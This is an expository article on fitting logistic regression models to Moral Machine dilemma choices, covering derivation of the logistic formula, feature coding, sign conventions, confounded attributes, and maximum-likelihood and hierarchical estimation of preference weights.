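# Logistic regression models of human moral choices and what their preference weights can and cannot show

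## The dilemmas, the data and the idea of a choice model

A logistic regression model of moral choice is a formula that takes a description of two groups, only one of which can survive, and gives the probability that a respondent will save the first. Researchers fit the formula to large numbers of recorded choices and often read the fitted numbers as a measure of how much respondents care about factors such as age, sex and the number of lives. The best-known data come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that launched in 2016.

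In one of its dilemmas, the brakes of a self-driving car fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing the road against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The respondent sees both outcomes as pictures, under the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and clicks on one of them.

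A choice model is meant to estimate how likely a respondent is to save the passengers and which features of the case affect that choice. A single answer cannot show which features mattered. Each side has three people, two male and one female, so neither number nor sex can explain a preference. But the passengers are younger, they are inside the car, they have broken no traffic rule, and the car can save them by carrying on. A respondent who saves them may care about one or more of these four features. To separate their effects, a researcher needs many dilemmas in which the features vary independently, with elderly people in the car as often as on the crossing and green signals as well as red ones. A regression on such data gives each feature a weight that measures how much it shifts the choice.

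### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The experiment's website opened in English in June 2016, and the team added nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017.

Awad and colleagues wanted to know what the public expects of self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. Their reasoning was largely practical, since people who reject the rules built into a car will not buy it or accept it on their roads, even if ethicists agree on those rules. An ordinary survey could not supply the data, because it tests one or two preferences at a time, while a dozen preferences in combination produce millions of possible scenarios. Comparing countries requires an even larger sample. A website that people would visit for fun and share with friends could collect enough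 responses to study many scenarios and compare countries, but its sample was self-selected, so Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

Twenty characters appear in the dilemmas: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each side of a dilemma has one to five characters.

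Dilemmas come in sessions of 13. Twelve of these examine six attributes, two dilemmas for each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (humans against pets) and number. The thirteenth is a random mixture of characters. The opening example has the form of an age dilemma, which is why the two sides match in everything about the characters except how old they are. In every dilemma the software also varies three features of the situation:

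- which group dies if the car stays on course, and which if it swerves;
- whether one group is inside the car or both are on foot;
- whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, crossing illegally or crossing where there is no signal.

This scheme yields about 26 million distinct dilemmas, not counting the random mixtures. Visitors could play as many sessions as they liked or quit partway through one, and they had almost no chance of seeing the same dilemma twice. Someone who completes a single session makes 13 decisions, only two of which focus on any given attribute. That is very little evidence about one person's priorities, so most of what the data can show is about groups of respondents.

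The scenarios leave out uncertainty, which limits what any model of these data can describe. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that death is the only possible harm and that every character in the car's path dies. The car also identifies every character without error. The team conceded that this is technologically unrealistic but said it kept the project manageable. Real driving mostly involves spreading risks of harm among road users, and a weight fitted to choices between certain deaths may not carry over to choices between a 2 percent and a 5 percent chance of injury.

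Every question also forces a choice between two options, with no way to decline, toss a coin or ask that the car treat both groups alike. In a second sample dilemma from the supplement, staying on course kills a female doctor who is crossing on red, and swerving kills a male doctor who is crossing on green. A respondent who thinks that sex should play no part can still choose on the basis of the signal or the swerve. If both doctors were crossing legally, the same respondent would have fewer grounds for choosing but would still have to click on one of them, and the dataset would record that click as a decision to spare a man or a woman.

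### Earlier surveys about lives and ages

Preferences inferred from answers like these are called stated preferences, because they are based on what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case and not on what they do. Economists had collected stated preferences about saving lives for decades before the Moral Machine, mainly because governments must compare safety programs that save people of different ages. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed more than 3,000 American households by telephone. They asked part of the sample to choose between a medical program that would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds and an equally expensive one that would save some number of 60-year-olds. They varied that number to estimate where the median respondent would switch. The estimates were about seven 60-year-olds for one 20-year-old,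 and eleven 60-year-olds for one 30-year-old.

*Are Some Lives More Valuable?* (Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2003) analyzed a Swedish survey in which 1,382 people each made seven choices between two road investment projects. Each project description gave the number of people saved (one to ten), their age group, and whether they were drivers or pedestrians. The inputs to the statistical model were the differences between the two projects in the number of people saved in each category. Researchers later treated the two sides of a Moral Machine dilemma in essentially the same way.

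The Swedish respondents also favored the young, but much less strongly. Those under 57 valued a 30-year-old pedestrian at 2.22 times a 70-year-old driver, and older respondents at 2.88 times. The true gap between the two surveys is probably wider, because the Swedes also valued pedestrians above drivers of the same age, which raises these ratios. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suspected that the format of the questions partly explained the gap. A person who gets only one question about age may use it to express the general view that the young come first, whereas a person who makes seven choices with changing numbers has to make trade-offs. They could not test this explanation with their own data, and the surveys also differed in country, decade and cause of death. Still, the ratio was eleven to one in one survey and less than three to one in the other, so neither should be read as a fixed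 fact about what people value.

Awad and colleagues cite this Swedish research as an example of surveys that test whether people would spare the young before the old. They name Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell's *Preferences for lives, injuries, and age* (2010) and the journal version of the road study, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson's *Are some lives more valuable?* (2008). Researchers continued to use this older kind of survey after the Moral Machine. *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024), by Habla, Kataria and colleagues, put dilemmas about self-driving cars to a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes, who made 12,815 decisions. The study varied the numbers of passengers and pedestrians, and different groups of respondents saw adults, jaywalking adults or children as the pedestrians. It covers only a small part of what the Moral Machine covers, but its representative sample supports conclusions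 about the Swedish population that the Moral Machine's 39.61 million decisions by volunteers cannot support on their own.

### From two values to a probability

The Swedish road study based its statistical method on the random utility model, which assumes that a person picks the option with the higher value. That value has a systematic part, which depends on things the researcher has recorded, and a random part, which covers everything else. The idea grew out of psychological work by Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s. The economist Daniel McFadden made it a practical method for studying choices such as whether to travel by car or bus. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden credited Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak.

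*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts two interpretations of the randomness in choice models. Psychologists treat choice itself as random, so the same person facing the same options may choose differently on another day. McFadden treats each person's choice as determined, and the randomness reflects only what the analyst does not know about people and options. The same formula, giving a 70 percent chance of saving the passengers, can therefore describe a population in which everyone wavers but leans towards saving them, or one in which seven people in ten would always save them and three never would. Moral Machine data are of little direct help in telling the two apart, because hardly anyone answered the same dilemma twice.

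The formula itself takes only a few steps. Let V(A) and V(B) be the systematic values of saving group A and group B, and let e(A) and e(B) be the random parts. The respondent saves A when

V(A) + e(A) > V(B) + e(B),

which is the same as

e(B) − e(A) < V(A) − V(B).

Write d for the difference on the right, V(A) − V(B). The probability of saving A is then the probability that the difference between the two random parts falls below d. To calculate it, one has to assume some shape for the randomness. McFadden's model uses the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)), and it takes the two random parts to be independent. Fix e(A) at some value x. The respondent saves A if e(B) is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Averaging this over all possible values of x gives

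P(A) = ∫ exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) · exp(−exp(−(x + d))) dx,

where x runs over all real numbers. With the substitution t = exp(−x), the integral becomes that of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) for t from zero to infinity, and the result is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

This is the logistic function, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two values are the same. The main reason for choosing the Gumbel distribution is that it gives this simple formula. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson instead assumed normally distributed noise, which gives the probit model, whose curve has nearly the same shape.

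The odds of saving A are the probability of saving A divided by the probability of saving B. Under the logistic formula, these odds equal exp(d), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is d. The difference in value is therefore measured in log-odds, the unit in which logistic regression reports its weights.

| Log-odds of saving A | Odds (A to B) | Probability of saving A | Probability of saving B |
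|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 12% |

Negative log-odds mirror the values in the table, so log-odds of −1 give a 27 percent probability of saving A. Equal steps in log-odds do not produce equal steps in probability. An attribute that adds 0.5 to the log-odds raises the probability of saving A from 50 to 62 percent in an evenly balanced dilemma, but by only about 4 percentage points when the probability is already 88 percent. This matters when comparing a logistic weight with the main results of Awad and colleagues, who reported average marginal component effects and did not fit a logistic regression. Each effect is the average change in the probability that a group is spared when one attribute changes, so it depends on the mix of dilemmas included in the average.

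The data can't show how much a respondent values either outcome on its own, because only the difference d enters the formula and anything that adds the same amount to both sides cancels out. A respondent who holds all life sacred and one who is fairly indifferent to strangers will have the same fitted weights if they make the same trade-offs.

The size of d reflects both how much respondents value the attributes and how noisy their choices are. The general version of the formula, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents it, multiplies every value by a scale that is inversely proportional to the spread of the random part. When there is little noise, the scale is large and even a slight difference in value nearly settles the choice, while a lot of noise keeps the probabilities close to one half. A single dataset yields only the product of scale and value. If two groups of respondents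 have the same priorities but one clicks carelessly, that group will show smaller weights on every attribute, and a reader could mistake inattention for moral indifference. Ratios between weights avoid this problem because the scale cancels.

The only part of the model left to specify is a rule for V, the systematic value of saving a group. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the logistic formula to the probability that a Moral Machine respondent would choose to swerve. They built V from weights on abstract features that several characters share, such as being old or female. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted the same kind of formula to about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their simplest model gave each of the twenty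 characters its own value and added these up, so the value of a group made up of a girl and a dog was the girl's value plus the dog's.

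## Turning a dilemma into numbers

Fitting either of these models requires turning each dilemma into a list of numbers, and the choice of list determines what the weights can mean. One dilemma is enough to compare the options. A boy and a girl are crossing the road in front of the car, and an elderly man and an elderly woman are crossing in the other lane, with no signal on either side. The car will kill the children if it stays on course and the elderly couple if it swerves.

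### A value for each character type

The most literal coding counts characters. In the fuller version of the model by Agrawal and colleagues, the value of a side is

V(side) = Σ u(i) · n(i) + Σ λ(m) · f(m).

Here n(i) is the number of characters of type i on that side, and u(i) is the value of one of them. Each f(m) is 1 if a certain moral principle applies to the side and 0 if it does not, and λ(m) is the strength of that principle. Agrawal and colleagues used two principles. A side loses value if saving it requires the car to swerve, and it loses value if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. With twenty character types, that makes 22 weights. In the example, the log-odds of saving the children are

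u(boy) + u(girl) − u(elderly man) − u(elderly woman) + λ(swerve),

where λ(swerve) is negative if respondents dislike swerving.

This coding requires few decisions in advance. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether a criminal has low social status or whether a pregnant woman counts as one life or two, because each has a separate value. The main assumption is that a girl in the left lane is worth as much as a girl in the right lane. But none of the 22 weights measures a preference for the young. To find one, a reader has to compare boys with men and elderly men, then girls with women and elderly women, and the two sets of comparisons may give different results.

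A researcher can also merge some of the twenty values. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier report on the same project, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tried one value for all characters, and then one value for humans and another for animals. That report also defines n(i) differently, as 1 if a type is present and 0 if it is absent, regardless of the number. The example gives the same result under both definitions because no type appears twice. But in a choice between one man and three men, the earlier definition codes the two groups identically, so anyone who reuses published weights needs to know which definition was used to fit them.

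Only dilemmas with groups of different sizes provide information about the overall level of the twenty values, and so about how much one more man is worth compared with nobody. When the groups are the same size, adding the same constant to every value has no effect, because the constants cancel. In a Moral Machine session, only the two number dilemmas and, usually, the random one have groups of different sizes, so the overall level is estimated from a small part of the data.

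Longer lists are not necessarily better. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes a list of 26 entries: the twenty characters, two entries about the number of characters and four about the situation. The researchers subtracted the entries of one outcome from those of the other, standardized the differences and used them as input to a neural network. A network can cope with that list, but a logistic regression would run into three problems:

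- The number of characters is the sum of the twenty counts. Raising the weight for number by 0.2 and lowering every character's value by 0.2 gives exactly the same predictions, so the data cannot settle either.
- One entry marks dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. It has the same value for both outcomes, and its difference is always zero.
- If the subtraction always runs in the same direction between swerving and staying, the intervention entry never varies. Standardizing subtracts the mean and turns it into a column of zeros, and a preference for inaction can then show up only in a separate intercept.

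### Characters as bundles of features

Kim and colleagues also started from counts, but they translated them into features that several characters share. Their list for each outcome, Θ, has 24 entries, which cover the surviving characters and some facts about the situation, such as how many of them are crossing on red. A matrix A of zeros and ones, with 18 rows and 24 columns, records which entries have which features. Multiplying the two gives the feature totals AΘ, and a weight w for each feature turns these into a value:

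u(Θ) = wᵀAΘ.

The probability that a respondent chooses to swerve is the logistic function of u(Θ₁) − u(Θ₀), where Θ₁ describes who survives a swerve and Θ₀ who survives if the car stays on course. A small piece of such a matrix is enough for the example:

| Feature | Boy | Girl | Elderly man | Elderly woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Female | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

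The children score 2 on "young" and 1 on "female", and the elderly couple score 2 on "old" and 1 on "female". The "female" terms cancel, so the log-odds of swerving to save the children are 2w(young) − 2w(old).

In this scheme a girl's value is w(young) + w(female). The feature coding is thus the character coding with an added restriction that each character's value must equal the sum of its features' weights. The restriction helps when data are scarce, because every choice that involves a girl, an elderly woman or a female doctor helps to estimate w(female). But it also assumes that being female changes a doctor's value by the same amount as a child's.

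The character values of Agrawal and colleagues give a rough test of that assumption. In one of their models, a woman's value exceeded a man's by 0.17 and a large woman's exceeded a large man's by 0.25, but a female doctor's exceeded a male doctor's by only 0.04. Interaction terms in that model may account for some of these differences. A single weight for "female" would hide any such variation, but a researcher can look for it by fitting both codings to the same data.

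Two details of Kim and colleagues' model affect what the weights mean. First, in their illustration, three pedestrians crossing on red give the red-light feature a value of 3, so the penalty grows with the size of the group, whereas Agrawal and colleagues subtract it once per side. Even if the two models agree about one person crossing illegally, they can make quite different predictions about five. Second, the printed equations have no separate constant for swerving. Unless a feature already records the maneuver, two otherwise identical groups each have a 50 percent chance of being saved, whichever one the car is heading for. Adding an intercept to the difference in value fixes this.

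### Differences between whole groups

The most compact coding describes each group by a handful of attributes and uses only the differences between the groups. A recent example comes from Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, a set of ten simulated environments for testing whether language models can design experiments and work out the rules behind the results. One environment, called Moral Machines, is a logistic regression with eight weights:

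- intervention: a preference for inaction;
- group: a preference for group 1, which Gandhi and colleagues label as the passengers;
- gender: a preference for sparing females;
- fitness: a preference for sparing the fit;
- social status: a preference for sparing people of higher status;
- age: a preference for sparing the young;
- human count: a preference for sparing more characters;
- species: a preference for sparing humans over pets.

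Gandhi and colleagues' program uses these weights to generate choices, and a language model then writes a sentence for each choice, as if a respondent were explaining it. In their example, the choice is between saving a boy and a girl or saving an elderly man and an elderly woman. Swerving saves the children, and the simulated participant prefers them because they are younger. The researchers recruited no human participants and did not estimate the weights from anyone's answers. The environment is therefore useful as a worked example of a model specification and as a source of artificial data with known weights, but it provides no evidence about what people prefer.

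One way to write such a model is

log-odds of saving group 1 = Σ β(k) · [x(k,1) − x(k,2)] + β(intervention) · s + β(group),

where x(k,1) and x(k,2) are the scores of the two groups on attribute k. The term s is +1 if group 1 survives when the car stays on course and −1 if saving group 1 takes a swerve. The last weight is a constant bonus for group 1. If the passengers always come first in a dataset, nothing in it can separate a liking for passengers from a habit of picking the first group. In the example everyone is on foot, so this weight is set to zero below.

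Eight weights are easy to read and compare, but none of them covers whether someone is crossing legally. The environment also uses only 18 of the Moral Machine's characters. It omits the ordinary man and woman, so only athletes and large people represent fitness, with no middle category.

Working with differences also avoids a problem with the effects that Awad and colleagues reported, which would shrink if the data included more dilemmas between groups of the same kind, such as men against men. In most of their data, all-male groups always faced all-female groups, and young groups always faced older ones. They later added a few dilemmas between similar groups but left them out of the main results. They expected that including them at equal weight would have halved the reported effects of sex, age, fitness, social status and species. This is because a group of men facing other men survives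 half the time whatever respondents think about sex. A logistic weight would not shrink for this reason, since the difference in sex is zero in those dilemmas and drops out of the formula.

The researcher still has to choose the scores. Scoring a child +1, an ordinary adult 0 and an elderly person −1 assumes that the step from child to adult matters exactly as much as the step from adult to elderly person. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) faced a similar problem with crossing signals, which were entered as a single number (0, 1 or 2). In an additive model, this forces state 2 to differ from state 0 by exactly twice as much as state 1 does. The paper mentions the usual remedy, a separate 0/1 input for each category. It also works for age, and if the two steps turn out to be about equal, the researcher can go back to a single score.

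### Adding up or averaging

Gandhi and colleagues describe their inputs only as the difference in attributes between the groups. They don't say whether a group's score is the total over its members or their average, and the two give different answers. Suppose the weight for youth is 0.5 and the weight for inaction is 0.2. Each child scores +1 and each elderly person −1, and saving the children requires swerving, so s is −1.

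With averages, the children score 1 and the elderly couple −1, a difference of 2. The log-odds of saving the children are 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is a probability of 69 percent. With totals, the children score 2 and the elderly couple −2, a difference of 4. The log-odds are then 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.8, which is a probability of 86 percent. With the same two weights, the model predicts a more lopsided split using totals than using averages.

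| Dilemma, with a swerve needed to save the children | Adding up | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One child against one elderly person | 69% | 69% |
| Two against two | 86% | 69% |
| Five against five | 99% | 69% |
| One child and an adult against one elderly person and an adult | 69% | 57% |

If all groups were the same size, the choice between totals and averages would hardly matter, because using totals would only make the fitted weights smaller. Moral Machine groups vary in size, so the two codings imply different things about how people choose. Totals imply that the preference for five children over five elderly people is five times as strong as the preference for one child over one elderly person, while averages imply that group size makes no difference to how much age counts.

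Agrawal and colleagues report figures that allow a test suggested by the last row of the table. In Moral Machine dilemmas with a boy on one side, an elderly man on the other and no crossing signal, respondents saved the boy 83 percent of the time when this required a swerve and 93 percent when it did not. With an ordinary man added to each side, the figures were 80 and 92 percent. Averaging halves the difference in age score, so on the log-odds scale it predicts about 63 and 82 percent. Using totals predicts no change, which is much closer to the results. The prediction from totals fails when the children are crossing illegally, because the share of respondents who swerved to save the boy fell from 64 to 52 percent when an adult was with him. Agrawal and colleagues think that respondents blame children less when no adult is crossing with them.

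These results are evidence against averaging over everyone in a group, but they do not show that two children are worth twice as much as one. To test this, a researcher would have to compare age dilemmas with one, two and five people on each side. If the preference for the young grows more slowly than the totals imply, a compromise is to include both the average and the total age score in the model and estimate a separate weight for each.

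Totals also make the weight for number depend on where the age scale has its zero. Suppose the weight for number is 0.8 and the weight for youth is 0.5. An additional adult, who scores 0 on age, is then worth 0.8, and an additional elderly person, who scores −1, is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If another researcher scores the elderly 0, adults 1 and children 2, every prediction can stay the same, but the weight for number becomes 0.3, the value of an additional elderly person. A paper that reports a weight for number should therefore specify which kind of person scores zero on everything else. Averages do not have this problem, because shifting the scale changes both groups' averages by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

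### Which direction is positive

A reader can't interpret an intervention weight of 0.2 without knowing which maneuver has the positive score. BoxingGym describes two of its weights in opposite ways. In the appendix, Gandhi and colleagues define the intervention weight as a preference for inaction and the gender weight as a preference for sparing females. The prompt that passes the same weights to the language model labels them as a preference for having to take an action and a preference for males. Unless the code reverses the signs of both weights before it fills in the prompt, a simulated participant who dislikes swerving will be described as liking it.

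In the averaged example, reversing the sign of the intervention term turns 0.8 into 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the probability of saving the children rises from 69 to 77 percent. This error is hard to notice from the result, because the children are still favored and both figures are plausible. The mistaken sign on gender has no effect here, because each side has one male and one female. It would change the probability only in dilemmas where the gender balance differs between the sides.

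Published studies of the Moral Machine code choices in different ways. Kim and colleagues model the probability of a swerve, Agrawal and colleagues the probability of saving the left side, and Gandhi and colleagues the probability of saving group 1. Awad and colleagues chose the direction of each effect so that all nine came out positive, so a positive value favors pedestrians, while a positive BoxingGym weight favors passengers. The tables in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* give the share of respondents who saved the left side, but the corresponding tables in the later paper give the share who killed it.

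Two quick tests catch most of these mistakes. The first is to put identical groups on both sides of the dilemma. With a weight of 0.2 for inaction, the group that survives if the car stays on course should have a 55 percent chance of being saved. If the chance is below 50 percent, the sign is reversed.

The other test is to swap the labels of the groups. Exactly one group survives, so the two groups' chances of being spared must add up to 100 percent. With the elderly couple as group 1, the averaged example gives log-odds of −0.8, or 31 percent, which adds up to 100 with the children's 69 percent. If a swerve is instead scored as 1 and staying as 0, with a weight of −0.4 and no intercept, the children get 65 percent and the elderly couple 27 percent, which add up to only 92. Scoring the two maneuvers +1 and −1 avoids this error.

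### Attributes that the scenario generator ties together

A regression can separate the effects of two attributes only if they vary independently somewhere in the data. The Moral Machine's software drew its dilemmas at random but under constraints, and Zhang and colleagues object that the dilemmas therefore lacked the full randomization this type of analysis requires. Awad and colleagues dealt with the constraints by estimating each effect on a suitable subset of dilemmas or by reweighting. This addresses the problem for their own estimates, but overlaps between attributes can still distort the weights if someone puts all the dilemmas into a single regression.

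**Humans and pets.** In a species dilemma, the software puts humans on one side and an equal number of pets on the other. Suppose a researcher scores each human +1 and each pet −1, adds up the scores on each side, and also counts the humans. Two people against two dogs give a species difference of 4 and a difference of 2 in the number of humans. Three against three give 6 and 3. The species difference is always twice the difference in the number of humans, so these dilemmas can determine only the combined effect of the two, not how to divide it between them. Number dilemmas help to separate the two weights, but only if an extra person is worth as much when added to a group of people as when compared with a dog.

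The remedy is to count all characters, including pets, which makes the difference in number zero in every species dilemma. BoxingGym leaves it unclear whether pets count, because it calls the weight "human count" but defines it as a preference for sparing more characters.

Pets also have no stated age, sex, fitness or status. If a researcher enters zeros for these attributes, a choice between a girl and a dog is coded as differing in youth and sex as well as species, and the weight for youth partly reflects choices that involved no old people. If refitting the model without the species dilemmas noticeably changes the weights for age and sex, those weights had included some of the preference for humans.

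**Larger and smaller groups.** For a number dilemma, the software puts the same one to four characters on both sides, then adds at least one more to one side, up to a limit of five on that side. It draws the extras from all twenty types. When a group's score is the total over its characters, the two groups' scores differ only because of the extras. Eighteen of the twenty types are human, so the larger group usually has the higher species score too. The extras also raise its status score on average, because five types count as high in what Awad and colleagues call social value (the two executives, the two doctors and the pregnant woman) and only two count as low (the homeless person and the criminal).

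Averaging creates a different overlap. If the smaller group is a boy and a girl, and the larger one is a boy, a girl and an elderly woman, the average age score drops from 1 to one third. A respondent who saves three people over two then appears to prefer the older group, and a model without a good term for number will underestimate the preference for the young. The modeller must also decide whether to count pets as zeros in the average or leave them out. A useful check is to compare the weight for number estimated from the full data with the weight estimated only from dilemmas in which all the extra characters are ordinary men and women.

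**Passengers and the law.** The crossing signal applies only to pedestrians, so passengers have no legal status. If a researcher scores legal crossing as 1 and everything else as 0, passengers get the same score as pedestrians crossing on red. In dilemmas between these two groups, the model then has no separate term for the illegal crossing, so respondents' reluctance to save pedestrians crossing on red lowers the estimated preference for pedestrians over passengers.

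Scoring legal +1, illegal −1 and everything else 0 is better, but it still assumes that the law counts half as much when pedestrians with a green light face passengers as when two groups of pedestrians face each other at a signal. The difference in scores is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, where one group always has green and the other red. To avoid these problems, Awad and colleagues compared passengers with pedestrians only where there was no signal, and estimated the effect of the law only from dilemmas between pedestrians. Someone with a pooled model can test the assumption by keeping these scores, adding a separate legality weight for dilemmas with passengers, and checking whether it is about equal to the weight for dilemmas between pedestrians. Agrawal and colleagues avoided the question by leaving passengers out, so their results don't cover them.

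The baby, the homeless person and the criminal have no stated sex. They are scored 0 for sex, which places them halfway between male and female, but respondents may not have seen them that way. If many respondents assumed the criminal was a man, the weight for status would include some of the effect of sex.

Sex dilemmas match each woman with her male counterpart, and age and fitness dilemmas pair characters of the same sex, but status dilemmas have no such matching. A woman can face a male doctor, and a homeless person can face a female executive. Three of the five high-status types are female, so the high-status side also tends to score slightly higher on the sex input when it faces people whose sex is not stated. Awad and colleagues restricted their main estimate of status to homeless people against executives because the other types differ in more than status. People may save a pregnant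 woman because of the pregnancy, or sacrifice a criminal because of the crime. Awad and colleagues report that the restriction made little difference to the result, but other researchers should test this with their own coding. They need only add a 0/1 input for "sex not stated" and separate inputs for the criminal and the pregnant woman.

Some attributes never occur together in a single character, such as old age with being a doctor, or being overweight with being an executive. The data therefore cannot show whether respondents would value an elderly doctor as an elderly person, a doctor or something in between, though an additive model still produces an estimate. Attributes do occur together within a group, but when two equally large groups of humans differ in both age and status, almost all the evidence comes from the one random dilemma in each session.

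Researchers can also make inputs overlap where the software did not. Agrawal and colleagues eventually added an input for dilemmas between humans and animals, and the preference for humans moved from the character values to this input and others. In the resulting model, a man and a dog have almost the same value (0.339 and 0.333), while the new input has a weight of 1.034 and further terms depend on the signal and on which side the car is heading for. In another of their models, without that input, the values are 0.692 for a man and 0.152 for a dog. When inputs overlap, a weight can only be interpreted together with the others.

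For the most general check, a researcher first uses only the table of inputs, without the choices, to calculate how strongly each pair of columns is correlated, both overall and within each type of dilemma, and to see whether any column is an exact combination of others. The researcher then invents a set of weights, generates artificial choices for the real dilemmas, and tests whether the fitting procedure recovers those weights. If two of the recovered weights are wrong but their sum is right, the data do not separate those two attributes. Methods that pull weights towards zero, such as ridge regression, will make the estimates more stable, but they use a mathematical rule to split the combined effect between the two attributes and add no evidence about how respondents would split it.

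This matters most when someone applies the weights to new cases. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes outcomes by 24 features and fits a set of weights for each country. One of its procedures uses each country's weights to choose between outcomes in 10,000 hypothetical pairs, where every feature takes a random value between −1 and 1 independently of the others. Moral Machine respondents never saw such outcomes. Where the original dilemmas kept two features together, the verdict computed for a country on a case that separates them depends on how the fit happened to divide the weight between them.

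## Fitting the weights for individuals and for a population

Once every dilemma is a row of numbers, researchers usually find the weights by maximum likelihood, which means picking the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Software normally does this, but a reader can do it by hand when there are only two weights.

### A fit with two weights

Take an invented example in which 200 people each answer one question about a child and an elderly person who are crossing in different lanes, with no signal. For 100 of them, the child survives if the car stays on course, and 78 save the child. For the other 100, saving the child requires a swerve, and 71 save the child. The model is

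log-odds of saving the child = β(age) + β(inaction) · s,

where s is again +1 for staying and −1 for swerving. Let p be the probability of saving the child by staying and q the probability of saving the child by swerving. The probability of getting exactly these 200 answers, known as the likelihood, is

p⁷⁸ · (1 − p)²² · q⁷¹ · (1 − q)²⁹.

The logarithm of this product has its peak in the same place and is easier to handle. Its slope with respect to p is 78/p − 22/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.78. In the same way, the best value of q is 0.71. The best-fitting probabilities are therefore the observed shares, and the weights have to reproduce them:

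β(age) + β(inaction) = ln(78/22) = 1.266

β(age) − β(inaction) = ln(71/29) = 0.895

The age weight is the mean of the two log-odds, 1.08, and the inaction weight is half their difference, 0.19. This age weight covers the whole step from an elderly person to a child. If a child scores +1 and an elderly person −1, as in the earlier examples, the step is 2 units, so the weight is 0.54 per unit.

Eight weights cannot match thousands of different dilemmas exactly, as two weights can match two shares, so a computer searches for the weights that maximize the log-likelihood. The logistic log-likelihood has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so any sound search method finds the same weights, provided that a maximum exists and no input is an exact linear combination of the others.

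The same data show how precise the weights are. The log-odds computed from k choices out of n have a variance of about 1/k + 1/(n − k), which gives 0.058 for the first group and 0.049 for the second. Each weight is half of a sum or difference of the two log-odds, so both weights have a standard error of 0.16. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.76 to 1.40 for age and from −0.14 to 0.51 for inaction. The two hundred answers therefore establish a preference for the child, but not whether these respondents have any preference for inaction.

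### Thirteen choices and eight weights

The method can fail for a single person. Suppose a respondent saves the younger side in both age dilemmas of a Moral Machine session, and nothing else in the session bears on age. The likelihood of these two answers rises towards 1 as the age weight grows, so no finite weight fits best.

In general, the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist if some set of weights predicts every choice correctly, because doubling those weights makes every recorded choice more probable, however large they already are (Candès and Sur, 2018, *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*).

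With 13 choices, some set of weights will usually predict every answer perfectly. Candès and Sur build on a result by Thomas Cover about answers that are pure coin tosses. In large datasets, some set of weights will almost certainly predict all such answers if there is more than one weight for every two observations. Eight weights for 13 choices exceed that limit, and Cover's counting formula for small samples gives an 81 percent chance that they can perfectly predict 13 random answers. This figure is only a rough guide because it assumes inputs without any special pattern, and Moral Machine inputs contain many zeros. Real preferences make a perfect fit more likely, since consistent answers are easier to predict. The character coding has 22 weights, which is more than the number of answers.

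One remedy is a prior, a probability distribution describing which weights are plausible before the person answers any questions. The researcher then maximizes the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior. With a bell-shaped prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the two answers in favor of the young give an age weight of 0.67, which means a 66 percent chance of saving the young next time. If ten out of ten answers favored the young, the weight would be 1.63 and the chance 84 percent.

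The estimate is now finite, but it depends heavily on the prior. With a standard deviation of 2, the same two answers give a weight of 1.48 and a probability of 81 percent, nearly as high as ten answers gave under the narrower prior. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) studies a prior whose shape is determined by the model and its inputs, so the researcher does not have to choose a width. This makes the procedure less arbitrary but adds no information about the respondent.

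### Borrowing from the group

Other respondents are a better source for the prior. In the model of Kim and colleagues, each person has separate weights, and these are spread around a group average:

w(i) ~ Normal(w(g), Σ(g)).

Here w(i) is the list of weights for person i, w(g) is the group's average, and Σ(g) is a covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries describe how much people's weights differ on each feature, and the other entries describe which weights go together. For example, Kim and colleagues expect people who give a high weight to infancy to also give a high weight to pregnancy, so a person's answer about a baby helps to estimate their weight for pregnancy even if they answered few questions about it.

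The procedure estimates all of these quantities together, so the group's choices determine the center and width of the prior for each member. Suppose, as an invented example, that the age weights in a group average 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A member who saves the young twice gets an estimate of about 1.20. A member who saves the elderly twice gets about 0.74, so the model still predicts a 68 percent chance that this person will save the young next time. This is a sensible guess if the group really is that uniform, because two answers could easily be a slip or a response to something else in the dilemma. But the guess is wrong if the person belongs to a small minority that firmly puts the elderly first, which a single bell curve cannot represent as a separate cluster.

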